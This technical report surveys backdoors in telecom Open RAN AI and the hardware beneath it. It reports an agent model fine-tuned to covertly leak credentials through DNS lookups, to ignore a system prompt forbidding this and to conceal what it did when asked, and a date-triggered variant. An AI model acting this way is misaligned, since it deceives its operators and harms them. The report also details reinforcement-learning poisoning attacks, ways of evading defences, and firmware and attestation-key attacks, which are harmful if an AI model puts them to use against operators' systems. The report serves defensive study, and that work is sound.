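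An attacker can tamper with training in several ways. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORAN-DEFEND* that training a good policy costs more than most operators can afford, so operators will buy trained policies from vendors and public repositories, and a malicious vendor can poison the training data directly. An honest vendor can also pass on a backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on developers who train their model alongside someone else's policy, for example as an opponent or a partner. The outside policy corrupts the training data through its behavior alone. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's peak success rate was above 90%, and it cut the victim's rewards by 80%.

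In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues planted backdoors without full access to the training process. One attack hides in the component that stores the model's experience during training, and a vendor might well install that component as a package. Another edits the weights of a finished model and needs no data.

### Four ways to poison the training

Uddin and colleagues tested their defence against four published attacks, all of which train the model to choose a harmful action when the trigger appears in its input. The attacks differ in when the attacker interferes and how much of the training they affect.

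| Attack | When it interferes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | While the model is gathering experience | Marks every step of half the training episodes with the trigger and reverses the rewards in them |
| BadRL | While the model is gathering experience | Marks only the steps where the choice of action matters most, according to the *Q* estimates |
| SleeperNets | After an episode ends | Marks one continuous stretch of the episode and rewrites the recorded rewards |
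| Q-Incept | After the experience is stored | Adds invented records in which the harmful action follows the trigger and earns a good reward |

TrojDRL is the simplest of these attacks and works like the example above. BadRL needs fewer poisoned steps, so it is harder to notice in the training data. SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter stored records, so the attacker needs access to a log or database but doesn't have to intercept anything during training. In all four, the attacker corrupts data and never directly overrides the model's actions.

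### Why a sealed xApp hides the backdoor

An operator that buys an xApp as a sealed program can see only the telemetry going in and the commands coming out. It therefore cannot use many established backdoor defences, which need the model's weights or training data. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs access to the model's internals to search for small input changes that flip its output.

The operator can still test the xApp from outside, but can't try every input. The xApp in the experiments reads eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. Even if each number could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 10⁴⁸. A trigger also doesn't have to be rare to escape the tests. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) studies in-distribution triggers, which are patterns that occur within the data a model normally sees. Such a trigger wouldn't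 stand out in the test logs.

Live monitoring may not help much, because a triggered xApp sends valid commands. Each decision also affects later ones, so the damage can continue well after the trigger.

### The projection defence, step by step

Uddin and colleagues clean the telemetry before it reaches the xApp, which they leave unchanged. Their method extends earlier work that other researchers had tested on two Atari games.

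The operator first records telemetry it knows is clean, for example by running the xApp in a closed test cell. Each window holds the last 20 readings of eight measurements: the bitrate, error rate, and coding scheme (how densely the base station packs data into the signal) for both downlink and uplink, the received signal power, and the downlink signal-to-noise ratio. The operator rescales these 160 numbers so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and computes the mean window *μ*. The main experiments used 2,048 clean windows.

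Next the operator finds the main directions in which clean windows vary. Telemetry is highly correlated. When a phone moves away from the mast, its signal weakens, its bitrate falls and its errors tend to rise, and each reading resembles the one before. Clean windows therefore lie close to a space with far fewer than 160 dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, ranks the directions by how much the clean windows vary along them. The operator keeps the strongest *d* (20 in the experiments) and stores them as the columns of a matrix *U*. Uddin and colleagues call the space these columns span the safe subspace.

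For every new window *s*, the defence keeps only the part that lies in the safe directions:

*ŝ* = *μ* + *U* *U*ᵀ (*s* − *μ*)

*U*ᵀ (*s* − *μ*) measures how far the window extends along each safe direction, and multiplying by *U* rebuilds a full window from those 20 numbers. The xApp receives *ŝ* instead of *s*.

The remainder is the length of what the projection removed:

*ρ*(*s*) = ‖*s* − *ŝ*‖

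A clean window loses little, so its remainder is small. The defence raises an alarm when *ρ* exceeds a threshold that 99% of the clean windows stay below.

Whether any of this works depends on where the trigger lies. If the attacker adds a change *Δ* to the window, the share of it outside the safe directions is

*η* = ‖*Δ* − *U* *U*ᵀ *Δ*‖ / ‖*Δ*‖

*η* ranges from 0, when the projection removes none of the trigger, to 1, when it removes all of it. Uddin and colleagues call *η* an energy fraction, but energy usually means squared length, and by that measure an *η* of 0.6 corresponds to 0.36 of the trigger's energy.

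With 160 numbers and 20 directions, the calculation takes about 6,400 multiplications per window, few enough for an xApp that must act within 10 milliseconds.

### An example with two measurements

Suppose the telemetry has only two measurements, both with a mean of 0, and clean readings always lie along the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The defence projects the true state, (4, 3), onto *u* by multiplying the two term by term, adding the products, and scaling *u* by the total. That gives 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), so the defence leaves a clean reading unchanged.

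Now take three triggers, each of length 2:

| Trigger | Reading after the attack | Reading after projection | Remainder *ρ* | Fraction outside *η* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 1.6) | (2.8, 4.6) | (4, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (−1.6, −1.2) | (2.4, 1.8) | (2.4, 1.8) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2.72, 2.04) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The trigger (−1.2, 1.6) is at right angles to the safe direction, so the projection restores the true state exactly, and the remainder of 2 would set off the alarm. The trigger (−1.6, −1.2) points exactly opposite to the safe direction. It turns the true state into another ordinary reading, so the defence passes it unchanged and the alarm does not go off.

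The trigger (−2, 0) changes only the first measurement. Its part along the safe direction is (−1.28, −0.96) and the part outside is (−0.72, 0.96), which has length 1.2, so *η* = 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. The defence removes the outside part, but the xApp still receives (2.72, 2.04) instead of the true (4, 3). Whether the backdoor fires depends on how much of the trigger is needed to activate it.

### Full recovery, under one condition

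In the main experiments, the trigger lowered the undefended model's return, the discounted total of its rewards, from slightly above 0 to about −4.7 for most of the attacks. With the defence, the return came back to within 0.05 of the clean value for all four attacks, which the team reports as 100% recovery. The defence also cut the rate at which the model took the harmful action by at least 99.5%. The remainder separated triggered windows from clean ones almost perfectly.

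But the team had built the triggers to suit the defence. They designed a change that lowers the bitrate and coding scheme and raises the error rate, then removed the part of it that lay in the safe directions. Every trigger in the main experiments therefore has an *η* of 1. An attacker has no reason to do this, and one who knew of the defence would do the opposite.

To their credit, Uddin and colleagues also ran the test without this restriction, and the results are much worse:

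| Attack | Trigger outside the safe directions (*η*) | Recovery, confined trigger | Recovery, unrestricted trigger | Recovery with an autoencoder, unrestricted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 100% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

The projection still worked against BadRL, whose trigger happened to lie almost entirely outside the safe directions. Against the other three attacks it recovered less than a quarter of the loss, and in a separate comparison in the same work it recovered only 7.5% for SleeperNets. The alarm also did little better than chance on those three attacks, and for TrojDRL the triggered windows often had smaller remainders than clean ones.

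The autoencoder in the last column is a small neural network that learns to compress and rebuild clean windows. It can capture nonlinear relationships between measurements, while the projection captures only linear ones. It recovered 94.7% or more for every attack and learned from clean data alone, so an operator could train one. This work did not test a trigger designed to get past the autoencoder, but an attacker with a copy of it could try to make one.

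Uddin and colleagues also trained a classifier that separated triggered from clean windows perfectly. It learned from examples of the trigger, which an operator wouldn't have, but its success does show that the altered telemetry is abnormal in some way. The classifier's features include checks on physical consistency, and it may have succeeded because the trigger lowers bitrate without a matching fall in signal strength.

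The defence also depends on a clean recording. When 10% of the recorded windows contained the unrestricted trigger, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the calculation included the trigger among the normal directions of variation. An operator that calibrated the defence on its live network during an attack could make it useless.

### What the experiment can and cannot measure

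The team used 16,482 windows recorded on Colosseum, in one scenario with stationary users. A recording can't react to what the xApp does, so the experiment does not test how a backdoored controller's actions would damage the network. The emulator tests by Lacava and colleagues are stronger evidence on that point, but they did not include this defence. Uddin and colleagues list a test on a live RIC as future work.

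The model also had only two actions, "nominal" and "harmful". On clean telemetry the nominal action is always right, so a program that ignored its input and always chose it would score as well as the clean xApp. A real controller picks among many actions based on small differences in the telemetry. The projection discards 140 of 160 dimensions, and this experiment gives little indication of whether a steering or scheduling model would still choose well from the remaining 20.

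The size of the reported damage depends mostly on a penalty the team chose. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the model's reward each time it took the harmful action. The return under attack was −4.91 with the penalty at 0.12, but only −0.16 with the penalty at 0. Fifty steps at 0.12 each, discounted, add up to about 4.7, nearly the whole loss. The experiment does show that the trigger reliably changed the model's choice, but the −4.7 does not measure harm to a network.

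It is also unclear whether the defence needs as little clean data as claimed. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with *n* = 8, but describe this in one place as eight clean states and in another as eight clean episodes of 50 steps each. Eight states cannot define 20 separate directions, so it seems more likely that *n* counts episodes, which would give about 400 states.

They also give a mathematical guarantee. If the trigger lies wholly outside the safe directions, the loss that remains after projection is at most

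*L* / (1 − *γ*)² · √(variance in the discarded directions) + estimation error

where *L* measures how sharply the policy can react to a change in its input. With *γ* = 0.99, as in the experiments, the factor 1/(1 − *γ*)² is 10,000. Even when the team kept 80 directions, the discarded variance was 0.69, which puts the bound at about 8,300 × *L*. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 100 in total, and the bound tells an operator something only if *L* is below about 0.012. They give no value for *L*.

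False alarms are the main practical drawback. The threshold lets about 1% of clean windows trigger an alarm, so an xApp that makes one decision a second would raise about 860 false alarms a day for each stream of telemetry it reads. These would come in clusters, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. The projection runs on every window regardless of alarms, so an operator could ignore single alarms and look only for sustained ones.

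### Triggers that unfold over time

A trigger can also be a sequence of events, none of which looks strange alone. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier defences that leave the model unchanged, including projection, deal mainly with single-step triggers. The projection defence uses a 20-step window, so a short sequence might show up in it, but a longer one could pass through as a series of ordinary windows.

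Their own method treats the search for a trigger as a game. It runs the suspect policy in a simulator, tries sequences of moves an adversary could make, and searches more heavily in the branches where the policy's reward falls furthest. It then replays the worst sequences to confirm that they reliably cause failures. In simulated O-RAN networks, this raised the share of hidden triggers found by more than 61 percentage points. The method suits a sealed xApp because it doesn't need access to the weights.

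The method needs a simulator that behaves enough like the network. It also can't tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness, since it looks only for sequences that make the policy fail, but the distinction hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to install an xApp. Once the xApp is running, the same search can replace an action with a safer one when a known trigger appears. In a competitive game between two simulated human figures, this raised the win rate from 35% to 53%, which reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

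### Who could inject the trigger into a live network

A poisoned xApp is harmless until the trigger appears in its input, so an attacker also needs a way to put it there. A second xApp with write access to the RIC's shared database, the Shared Data Layer, could place the trigger where the poisoned one would read it. *Black Box Evasion Attacks on Data Driven Open RAN Apps* (Khoja, 2026) lists lapses that would allow this, such as badly configured access policies and default passwords. Its example from a real operator is a flaw that exposed the locations of Virgin Media O2's mobile customers for two years, a failure of basic security that did not involve an xApp.

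*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to think that xApps might have such access. It cites a study by the O-RAN Alliance's own security group that found no robust authentication or authorisation for the platform's databases. The researchers then assumed a malicious xApp with write access and used it to attack security monitoring. They started with 1,016 signalling messages, which phones and the network exchange to set up connections, and replaced letters in five of them with near-identical letters from other alphabets. All ten versions of an anomaly detector crashed at the first altered message.

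This is evidence that altered data can disable another program on the same platform, but the experiment used a stored dataset and didn't test a backdoor. Better error handling would prevent the crash, although the detector would then have to skip the messages it couldn't read. The team's proposed replacement, a language model, read all the messages but detected attacks poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of at most 0.32.

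Khoja also points out that an attack on an xApp has to fit within the xApp's short control loop. This is hard for attackers who must compute a new disturbance for each reading. A backdoor makes it easier, because the attacker chose the pattern during training and only has to insert it.

A base station could also supply the trigger. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes a malicious cell in a simulated network that misreports its own measurements to the traffic-steering xApp. The xApp acted on the reports and sent the cell more phones, raising its average number of users from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of about 149%. (The paper calls this "248.5% greater", but 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27.) This xApp had no backdoor, but a cell that can make up plausible telemetry could also report a trigger. The paper adds that an attacker might get control of a cell through its supply chain. It also proposes a detector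 for false reports, called MARRS.

Lacava and colleagues assume the attacker takes a third route, tampering with data on the E2 interface between base stations and the RIC. They cite experiments in which such tampering was possible because the interface lacked authentication, and others in which compromised phones or radio jammers distorted the measurements themselves.

None of these works demonstrates the delivery of a backdoor trigger in an operator's live network. An attacker would need access both to the model's training and to a point near the telemetry, and an operator can defend either. Limiting each xApp to the data it needs, and rarely granting write access, would block the route through the shared database. Katsis and colleagues list the lack of precise limits on what xApps may do among the gaps in current O-RAN guidance. If the xApp reads the shared database directly, a filter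 that cleans telemetry on its way into the database would miss a trigger written there.

A malicious vendor may not need telemetry. It writes the xApp's code as well as its model, so it could program the code to act on a certain date. The projection defence addresses the narrower case in which only the model is corrupt.

### An agent whose weights leak secrets

A model's situation can also trigger its backdoor. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski of the security company JFrog fine-tuned the open language model Qwen3-8B to steal a credential as soon as it runs as an agent. They trained only an adapter, which took about three hours on an Apple laptop chip.

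In an ordinary chat, the model behaves like a normal, helpful assistant. When it has a tool that runs commands, it uses its first turn to read a secret from the program's settings and send it out, piece by piece, inside DNS lookups. Then it answers the user's question without mentioning what it did. As with torchtriton, this works even when a sandbox blocks web traffic, as long as DNS is open.

The team tested five formats for calling tools under nine conditions each, and the model behaved as trained in all 45 combinations. In 25 of them it was supposed to send the secret, and in the rest it was supposed to fail quietly or stay silent, for instance because the machine was offline or no tool was available. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never attempted a theft in 24 tests. The altered model still acted in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told it not to, and it revealed nothing in ten trials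 when asked directly what it had run.

The attack works only if the agent's software runs the command without asking anyone, the command can reach a secret, and the machine's DNS lookups eventually get to the public internet. An operator can stop it by removing any one of these conditions. In the tests, a DNS server that answered only for approved domains stopped the leak and exposed the attack by logging the refused lookups. An operator can also detect the attack by planting a fake credential and watching for it in the DNS logs. The model issued exactly the same command every time, so once one victim had published it, others could find it by searching their logs. However, an attacker could train the model to vary the command.

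This was a laboratory demonstration with a fake secret. It matters for telecom because an operator that evaluated a network agent only by chatting with it would miss the behavior. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe SilentCall, another 2026 experiment, in which an agent behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year, then sent out credentials on at least 99.6% of the requests that met the condition. A test in any earlier year would have missed this unless the tester changed the clock.

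### How well detectors find backdoors in language models

An operator with a language model's weights can do more to check for a backdoor than one with a sealed xApp, but current detectors are still unreliable. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

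Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found one. They kept finding generic jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get a model to drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. It inserts each candidate word or phrase into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows.

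That success depends on the trigger being among the candidates. The team had added it to a pool of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens (words or pieces of words). A defender would have to include it by luck or by exhaustive search. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, which requires a lot of computation but is possible. Trying all pairs from the same pool would take 24,000 times as many. Some backdoors in the collection have no fixed trigger phrase. In one type, the model turns negative whenever a certain person comes up.

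Hughes and colleagues did find side effects that could help reveal a backdoor. Some backdoored models had unusual results on truthfulness tests, and many became easy to jailbreak in general. An unusually easy-to-jailbreak model deserves suspicion even if nobody finds its trigger, though careless fine-tuning can have the same effect.

Other methods try to get the model to output its trigger, since models memorise parts of their training data, but the results are weak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the approach of one such scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed six open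 models their own answers, and triggers appeared at rates between 0% and 7.0%. The test conditions favoured detection, because 80% of the user messages in the training data contained a trigger, and a careful attacker would use far fewer.

The most promising result comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. However, both models tested were tiny by current standards. One has 360 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Qwen3-8B. The ranking also failed on eight models that Khilar had trained to hide the trigger from it. The trigger still ranked first at some single point in each of those networks, but a defender wouldn't know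 which point to trust.

All of these methods look for trigger words, and the JFrog model has none. An operator would do better to run the agent in a sandbox with the same tools it will have in the network, a fake credential and full DNS logs. This test would have exposed the JFrog model in the first conversation. To catch SilentCall, the tester would also have to think of moving the clock forward.

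## Firmware on the servers that run network AI

Testing an agent or an xApp in a sandbox does not check the server it will run on. On 21 October 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that it was working with Nokia to deploy AI-RAN servers with Nvidia processors, from cell sites to central hubs. Each server starts from firmware that the operator did not write. Malicious code in that firmware would run beneath the radio software and any security tool the operator installs.

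### The computer inside the server

Supermicro's planned cell-site model holds two computers in one short chassis, each with an Nvidia Grace processor and a GPU. Customers are due to test it late in 2026, and Supermicro plans to put it on general sale in the first half of 2027. The hub model, which is already on sale, has up to eight GPUs, two x86 processors (the type that Intel and AMD make) and up to 6 TB of memory.

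Server boards of this class usually also carry a much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, flash chip and network connection, and it stays on as long as the server has power, even when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or read its temperatures. At a cell site, these tasks would otherwise require a visit from a technician.

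The controller is an attractive target for the same reason. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, notes that the controller's firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has access to all of the server's resources. Antivirus software on the server cannot inspect this firmware, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove it because it sits on the controller's own chip.

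### How altered firmware passed Supermicro's check

In 2025 Binarly, another firmware security company, showed that an attacker could alter Supermicro's management firmware and still get it past the signature check. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how the check works. The controller reads Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature *s* from the new image. It then reads a table in the new image that lists the signed regions, such as the bootloader (the program that starts first) and the kernel (the core of the operating system). It joins those regions end to end and computes their hash:

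*h* = SHA-512(*R*₁ ‖ *R*₂ ‖ … ‖ *R*ₙ)

Finally, it runs Verify(public key, *h*, *s*) and installs the image if the signature matches.

The controller read the table from the image it was checking, so whoever prepared the image could decide what the controller would hash, without breaking the cryptography. Suppose a genuine image has three blocks of code, A, B and C, followed by an empty fourth block, and its table tells the controller to hash blocks 1, 2 and 3. An attacker copies B into block 4, writes malicious code into block 2 and changes the table to 1, 4, 3. The controller still hashes A, B and C, as Supermicro did, so the signature matches. At the next start it runs the malicious code in block 2.

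Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits Alexander Tereshkin of Nvidia with discovering the flaw. Binarly then found a way around each fix until January 2026.

| Disclosed | Identifier | Found by | What the attack got round |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Nvidia | The original check |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | Binarly | The repair of CVE-2024-10237 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly | A different version of the check, on other boards |
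| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | Binarly | The repair of CVE-2025-7937 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly | The repair of CVE-2025-6198 |

The first fix restricted where each region could be and which regions could count as signed. Ivanov bypassed it by putting a false table ahead of the genuine one, with a single entry that covered all the genuine content. For CVE-2025-6198, he changed 512 bytes of the kernel on the X13SEM-F board and confirmed through the board's debugging pins that the altered kernel was running.

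Supermicro's bulletin lists the X13SEM-F as fixed as of firmware version 01.03.38. A later article, *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), reports that version 01.03.47 still lacked the necessary checks. An administrator who had followed the bulletin could reasonably have believed the board was safe.

One of the September patches also removed checks that the January 2025 patch had added, which made the next attack easier. The January 2026 patches address the cause. On one type of board, the controller now confirms that the table it reads is the same one it hashes. On the other, it allows signed regions in only two places. Ivanov concluded that the patches work and also stop attackers from reinstalling an older, vulnerable version.

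He was concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. He was also concerned that, on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that ran the old ones, so an attacker who already has full control of the controller might be able to bypass them.

### Access, severity and known use

To use these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the controller or must trick an administrator into installing the altered image. The Hacker News (2025) gives severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 for the two flaws that Binarly disclosed in September. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates CVE-2025-12007 higher, at 7.2.

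The need for administrator access rules out most outsiders, but not a contractor who sets up servers before installation or a supplier with a compromised download site. The attacker gains persistence because the altered firmware survives restarts and a reinstallation of the server's operating system.

Supermicro confirmed Binarly's findings and assigned the identifiers. According to Binarly's timeline, it reported the last flaw on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later and disclosed it publicly on 17 January 2026. Supermicro said in its bulletin on the original flaw that it knew of no malicious use.

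CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation of the two September flaws, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025). However, CISA assessed CVE-2025-7937 on 20 September 2025, a day after the record appeared, so its assessment does not cover any later exploitation.

Neither of the boards Binarly tested is one of the new AI-RAN models, and these flaws may never have affected those models. But Supermicro's bulletin lists G1 and G2 boards, the series the company builds for Nvidia's Grace processors, as affected. An operator buying the cell-site model should ask which management firmware it ships with and whether that version includes the January 2026 checks.

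### The MegaRAC flaw

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the widely used management firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. MegaRAC accepts some requests from the server it manages, and it used text in a request's header to determine where the request came from. By changing that text, an attacker elsewhere on the network could skip the login and get full administrator rights.

Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, says an attacker who exploits it could install malware, rewrite firmware, damage hardware with excess voltage or keep a server restarting indefinitely. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the maximum, and its disclosure date as 11 March 2025.

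On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". According to Eclypsium, this was the catalogue's first flaw in a management controller. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* shows that federal agencies had until 16 July to act. CISA's alert does not describe the attacks or name victims, so it does not show whether anyone used the flaw against a telecom operator.

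An attacker could combine flaws of these two kinds. A flaw like MegaRAC's gives the attacker the administrator access that the Supermicro attack requires, and a flaw like Supermicro's lets the attacker stay on the server after the owner repairs the login. The MegaRAC and Supermicro flaws affect different firmware, and no one has reported an attack that combines them on one machine.

Endless restarts would be especially disruptive in a mobile network. Eclypsium warns that staff may be unable to stop them without going to the machine, and an attacker who reached the operator's management network could trigger them at many cell sites at once. Keeping the controllers on a separate network, with no default passwords, would make both flaws much harder to exploit.

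### Flaws, malicious updates and implants

Nobody is known to have planted either flaw, so neither counts as a supply chain attack. There is plenty of public evidence of accidental flaws in management firmware, including real attacks on MegaRAC.

The evidence for malicious updates comes mostly from demonstrations. Ivanov's altered images ran on real boards, but he made them himself. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole server from a cloud company could leave altered management firmware on it, which would still be there for the next customer. An operator that buys or leases refurbished servers faces much the same risk.

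An implant fitted before delivery is harder to document, because the victim has to find it and then establish when it was fitted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting implants. None of the works on Supermicro or MegaRAC firmware reports such a case, and the disputed 2018 reports about Supermicro boards concerned added chips, not firmware. Updating the firmware would not reliably remove an implant, because a malicious controller could falsely report that the update had succeeded.

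### From a root of trust to a remote check

A server's defences against altered firmware build on one another, so a gap in an early one weakens the rest.

The checks start with a root of trust, a small piece of code or a key that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware so that no update can change it. When the controller powers on, this code runs first and checks the signature on the bootloader. The bootloader should then check the kernel, and the kernel should check the programs it starts. Ivanov found that the root of trust on the X13SEM-F covered only the bootloader, so his altered kernel could run.

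Measured startup adds a record. Before each stage hands over to the next, it computes a hash of the next stage and adds it to a protected register:

*M*ₙ = *H*(*M*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(stage *n*))

The register resets to a fixed value at each restart, and software can otherwise add to it but not set it directly. An altered kernel therefore changes the final value, and malicious code that runs later has no practical way to restore the expected one.

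Measured startup records firmware as it loads but, unlike a signature check, does not block bad firmware. The record can show that the signature check let bad firmware through, as long as the stage that does the measuring has not been compromised. A corrupted bootloader could load a malicious kernel and record the hash of the genuine one.

The operator also has to check the recorded measurements, which it can do through attestation. The device signs them with a key that only it holds and sends them to a remote checker, which compares them with approved values. An operator with thousands of sites can run the checker centrally and refuse to trust any server that fails.

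### One exchange with a cell-site server

Suppose a server at a cell site restarts after a power cut and needs the key that decrypts its AI models. In a typical design, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The checker in the operator's core network sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's security chip signs the nonce together with its startup measurements and returns the report.
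3. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs a report on its own firmware and settings with a key unique to that chip.
4. The checker traces the certificates for both keys back to the manufacturers and looks for them on the manufacturers' lists of revoked certificates.
5. It confirms that both reports contain the nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and compares the measurements with those of approved versions.
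6. If everything matches, the checker sends the key. Otherwise, the server stays out of service until somebody finds out why.

The checker must also reject outdated firmware versions, since a genuine old release with a known flaw still produces valid measurements. It must also confirm that the two reports come from the same machine, because an attacker could otherwise pair a report from one computer with a report from a GPU in another.

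A report from the main processor or GPU may not cover the management controller, whose firmware sits on a separate chip. To cover the flaws in Supermicro's firmware, the operator would also need measurements from the controller. Supermicro did not say in its announcement which of these reports the cell-site model can produce.

For GPUs, Nvidia's release notes list a software kit for attestation and a verifier that the server's owner can run locally. Nvidia warns of false alarms on its Hopper GPUs, because repairing a faulty memory channel changes the measurements and older drivers then report a mismatch on a genuine chip. An operator that automatically shut down every site that failed attestation would sometimes cut off customers because of a legitimate repair.

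Independent researchers also have trouble judging how well the GPU protects secrets, because the system is proprietary and has few detailed specifications, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The paper covers the Hopper design, an earlier generation than the GPU in the cell-site model.

### TEE.fail: stealing the key that signs the reports

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the device. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how to steal this key from a server in an attack they called TEE.fail. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where a processor isolates and encrypts a program's data so that even the server's administrator can't read it. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

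The attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

They could read the data's meaning because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. For a given key *K* and memory address *a*, the same data *P* always produces the same encrypted value:

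*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

An attacker who sees the same *C* twice at one address therefore knows that the data was the same both times. That is enough to attack a digital signature. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a fresh secret number *k* for each signature, and programs often process *k* a few bits at a time by looking up entries in a table. The team made a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, then matched each value the program used against it. Each match revealed a few more bits of *k*.

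An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. Once *k* is known, the private key *d* follows from simple arithmetic:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *z* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a fixed public number. One signing operation was enough to leak an Intel attestation key.

The attack requires administrator rights on the machine as well as physical access. The interposer covered only one of the machine's 16 memory channels, so the team modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to control the timing of the protected program and force it to use main memory instead of the processor's cache.

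The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning it passed as fully patched. With its key, the team could sign false reports that programs running without TDX protection had it. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running their own workload unprotected, by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. They only had to break the Intel protection used to verify the machine around the GPU, not the GPU itself.

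On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, researchers extracted signing keys from an encryption program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from software attackers, but it does not hide the signals on the memory connection.

### What the manufacturers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

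The replies fit how the companies describe these products, which rely on a data centre's owner to keep intruders out. But they leave customers without a fix. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write, which resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. The paper concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

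After the researchers published a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. A checker that uses an old copy of the lists, such as the sample tool supplied with the bot, will still accept the fakes.

Later work suggests that an attacker may not need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host forges AMD attestation reports without physical access. In a telecom network, an intruder who had taken over the server's own operating system might be in a similar position to that host.

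### The cell site as a physical target

Intel and AMD assume that servers sit in a guarded building, which cell sites lack. However, the TEE.fail equipment would not fit the server planned for cell sites, because that server's Grace processors use memory soldered beside them, with no removable modules to put an interposer under. Chuang and colleagues did not test Grace processors. The hub server, with x86 processors and DDR5 memory, is closer to the machines they attacked, but an operator can guard a hub more easily. Soldered memory makes an attack harder, but the cell-site server may still be vulnerable.

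An attacker who can open the cabinet may have simpler options. The controller's firmware is on a flash chip, so with suitable tools the attacker might rewrite the chip directly and skip the update check. On a board like the X13SEM-F, where startup checks cover only the bootloader, an altered kernel would then run without the attacker needing any of Binarly's techniques. The attacker could also steal the server and work on it elsewhere.

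Opening a cabinet and fitting equipment to a server normally takes it offline, so if an unexplained outage coincides with a door alarm, operators should run a fresh attestation and inspect the server before restoring its keys. Power cuts alone are too common at cell sites to justify sending a technician each time.

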